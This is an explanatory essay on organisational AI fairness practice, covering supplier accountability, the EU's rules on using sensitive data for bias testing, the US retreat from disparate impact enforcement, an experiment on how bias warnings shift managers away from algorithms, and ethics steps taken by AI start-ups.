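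Some leading firms now require AI tools to meet set risk thresholds before they deploy them. A product that falls short can't go ahead until somebody deals with the problem, much as the Stanford panel can hold back a grant. It still matters who sets the threshold and who can waive it. Deng and colleagues recommend naming the people responsible and giving staff a clear way to raise concerns with someone more senior. Two of the studies they reviewed also suggest ways for employees to raise concerns outside the company, but it is unclear who would support these whistleblowers.

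### Building on another company's model

Many companies now build products on models that another company trained. If the product is a symptom checker, for example, the model's supplier may know what was in the training text but not how patients use the product, while the company that built the product has the opposite problem. Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its suppliers' decisions.

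The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, provides a partial remedy. When a company turns another maker's AI system into a high-risk one, the original maker must give that company adequate technical documents, explain the system's known limitations and ways it can fail, and provide access for testing. The original maker can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

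A company that makes a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the supplier of any model inside it, covering the information and access the company needs to follow the law. Like the other duties for high-risk systems, this one has no track record yet. In the meantime, the symptom-checker company can ask for the same information before it signs a contract, while the supplier still wants its business.

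### Data about ethnicity and other sensitive traits

To find out whether a model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, a team needs data on people's ethnicity. European privacy law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and several other matters. Age and sex are not on that list, so testing for bias by age or sex faces fewer legal obstacles.

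The AI Act originally let only the makers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to makers and users of other AI. For these added groups, the possible bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Anyone who relies on the exception must show that using the data is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

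- Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The team limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the team documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The team deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
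- The team records why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

The new rule removes one excuse for not testing, but it doesn't require the added groups to test. Its conditions also make testing harder. A hospital that can't pass patients' ethnicity to a software maker will have to run the test itself, perhaps with the maker's code. A team that deletes the data after fixing a bias may be unable to repeat exactly the same test when it next changes the model, so it should at least keep the totals for each group, the test code and a description of the sample.

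Privacy advocates worry more about misuse. The National Law Review reports that two EU data-protection bodies asked in January 2026 for tight limits and strong safeguards. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive personal data. A leaked list of people's religions or illnesses could do great harm. But a company without such data can't test for ethnic bias, so it can truthfully say it has found none even if the bias exists.

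### American policy since 2025

While the EU was making bias tests easier, the US federal government was removing some reasons to do them. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits the models that federal agencies may buy. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that the policy lets the government use contracts to discipline developers, because terms such as "political bias" are so open to dispute. The law firm Seyfarth considers the order's immediate reach fairly narrow, because it covers only federal purchases.

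In its AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, the government told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. The guide, *AI RMF 1.0*, carries a notice that NIST is revising it. It is voluntary, but companies have been building it into their procedures, so a change in its wording could affect what they check.

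The retreat from "disparate impact" may matter more. Under this legal standard, a policy can be discriminatory if it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended the harm. Most of the biased systems described so far would be hard to challenge without this standard. Nobody has shown, for example, that the makers of the hospital software meant to disadvantage black patients.

In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating unintentional harm of this kind as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission followed in August, joining other agencies including the consumer-finance regulator. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment regulator plans to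 withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers check their hiring for unintended discrimination. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

The Federal Trade Commission argues that disparate impact cases exceed its powers and in effect make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The second objection has some force against methods that deliberately treat groups differently, such as Amsterdam's reweighting by nationality, but less against replacing a poor label. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know patients' race to find the fault in the hospital software, but the repaired model didn't use race.

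None of these changes forbids companies to test for bias. A law still applies when an agency declines to enforce it, so workers may still be able to sue employers themselves. But employees who used to warn that the regulator could fine the company have lost a useful argument. Deng and colleagues stopped collecting papers in August 2025, a month after the order, so their review can't show whether companies have cut back.

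### When warnings lead managers to drop AI

Fear of legal trouble doesn't always lead to fairer decisions. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) describes an experiment with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Each participant read two short cases, one about hiring and one about lending, and recommended whether the company should adopt an algorithm. Both cases disclosed that the algorithm's results differed between men and women.

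In the research behind the cases, the existing process had produced larger gaps than the algorithm. A third of the participants saw this comparison, a third could click to see it, and the rest were not told about it. Before the second case, some participants read an article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, others read one arguing that algorithms can still be less biased than people, and the rest read no article.

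The first article lowered participants' recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a typical manager would move from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. The article also raised participants' estimates of the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity by 0.19 standard deviations. The second article raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations and lowered the estimated risk of lawsuits and bad publicity by 0.12.

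Managers who read that bias was inescapable favoured human review even when the algorithm reduced the gap between groups, and even when they imagined engineers had spent six months on the problem. Some results suggest they were also less interested in seeing how the existing process performed. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human judgements are harder to audit, so rejecting the algorithm may protect a company from lawsuits without making its decisions fairer.

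The cases were hypothetical, and only about half of the participants said they made, or might make, such decisions at work. The experiment also used only one article for each view, and another article with the same message might have had a different effect. Still, the result suggests that if ethical reviewers report only that a model is biased, managers may return to a worse process. Reviewers should report the model's error rates alongside those of the people it would replace. Amsterdam could do this because it had tested its caseworkers.

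The wording of the warning seems to matter too. In the experiment on engineers, a reminder that algorithms can be biased led to more accurate predictions. The reminder left the engineers with a problem they could act on, whereas the managers read that the problem had no full solution.

A companion experiment, also with about 500 people, tested whether mathematical language makes an argument more persuasive. Some participants read a plain report by a sociologist, and others read the same points from a physicist, with equations that added no information. The mathematical version raised recommendations of the algorithm by 0.27 standard deviations when the report favoured it and lowered them by 0.21 when the report opposed it. Reviewers should therefore explain a fairness measure in plain words before showing the formula.

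### Start-ups

A start-up may run out of money before it finishes a careful review. Dropping a doubtful dataset can delay its only product, and refusing a customer can cost it a large part of its income. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI start-ups in early 2021 for *Ethical AI Development* and received 225 responses. Of the 160 firms in the main results, 93 (58%) had written ethical principles for AI. The table shows what the 160 firms had done.

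| Action | Firms | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down business because of their principles | 37 | 23% |
| Dropped training data because of their principles | 33 | 21% |
| Dismissed an employee because of their principles | 10 | 7% |
| Considered diversity when choosing data | 74 | 46% |
| Sought expert advice | 56 | 35% |
| Offered training on unconscious bias | 43 | 27% |

More than half of the firms with principles had taken at least one of the first three steps, each of which involved some sacrifice. So the principles had some effect at many firms, though a firm could have turned down the same business without them. Almost two-thirds had not sought expert advice, one of the cheaper steps on the list.

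Firms that had devoted staff or resources to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, or had deleted data because of it, were about 24 percentage points more likely to have ethical principles. They were also 18 points more likely to have dropped training data because of those principles. Firms that shared data with a large technology company were 23 points more likely to have principles, perhaps because the large companies asked for them or chose careful partners.

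Only about 6% of the firms contacted for the survey replied, and those that cared about ethics may have been more likely to do so. The survey also predates the boom in chatbots, and a start-up that pays to use a large supplier's model has less training data of its own to drop. The EU now lets smaller companies use a simplified technical documentation form. This reduces the paperwork, but a company still has to find someone who knows, for example, why a hospital's records have gaps.

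### Regulation and form-filling

Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies used the law to win their managers' support. A budget request is easier to defend if the company needs the work to sell its product. Even the prospect of a law can help, since some companies wrote policies and created jobs before any regulator could penalise them. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, and Deng and colleagues link this to existing privacy laws. The start-up survey fits this explanation, but some firms may have both prepared better for the GDPR and written ethical principles because they were already careful.

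Other motives seem weaker or less reliable. Some teams won support for making their models easier to explain once customers asked for it. But patients and welfare claimants usually aren't the customers, so a company may hear little from them before something goes wrong. Practitioners also tell managers that ethical work protects the company's reputation, but according to several studies, this argument can lead to work meant mainly for publicity.

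But a legal duty doesn't ensure that anyone does the work well. Studies of finance, personnel management and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on American employers. After discrimination laws came in, employers set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where their practices had changed little.

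The same could happen to the EU's impact assessments. The amended AI Act lets an organisation reuse parts of its data-protection assessment in its assessment of fundamental rights, and requires the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire template. EDRi fears that organisations will use this as a shortcut and consider only risks to personal data. A welfare department could then describe in detail how it stores applicants' bank records without asking whether its model wrongly flags women more often than men. But making staff write the same description twice would take time they could spend on that question.

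Postponing the high-risk duties may also weaken the law as a motive for companies to do this work. If they act because they expect a law, a later deadline gives busy managers a reason to put it off. The EU gave good reasons for the postponement, including late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Regulation looks like the best available way to get staff and money for this work, but a poor way to make sure the work achieves anything. Deng and colleagues suggest that the law should require organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. For instance, an inspector could ask the hospital group which labels it compared, which patients each one would have selected, and what it changed in response. The group could answer easily if it had compared the labels before building the model, but would struggle to reconstruct the answers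 afterwards.
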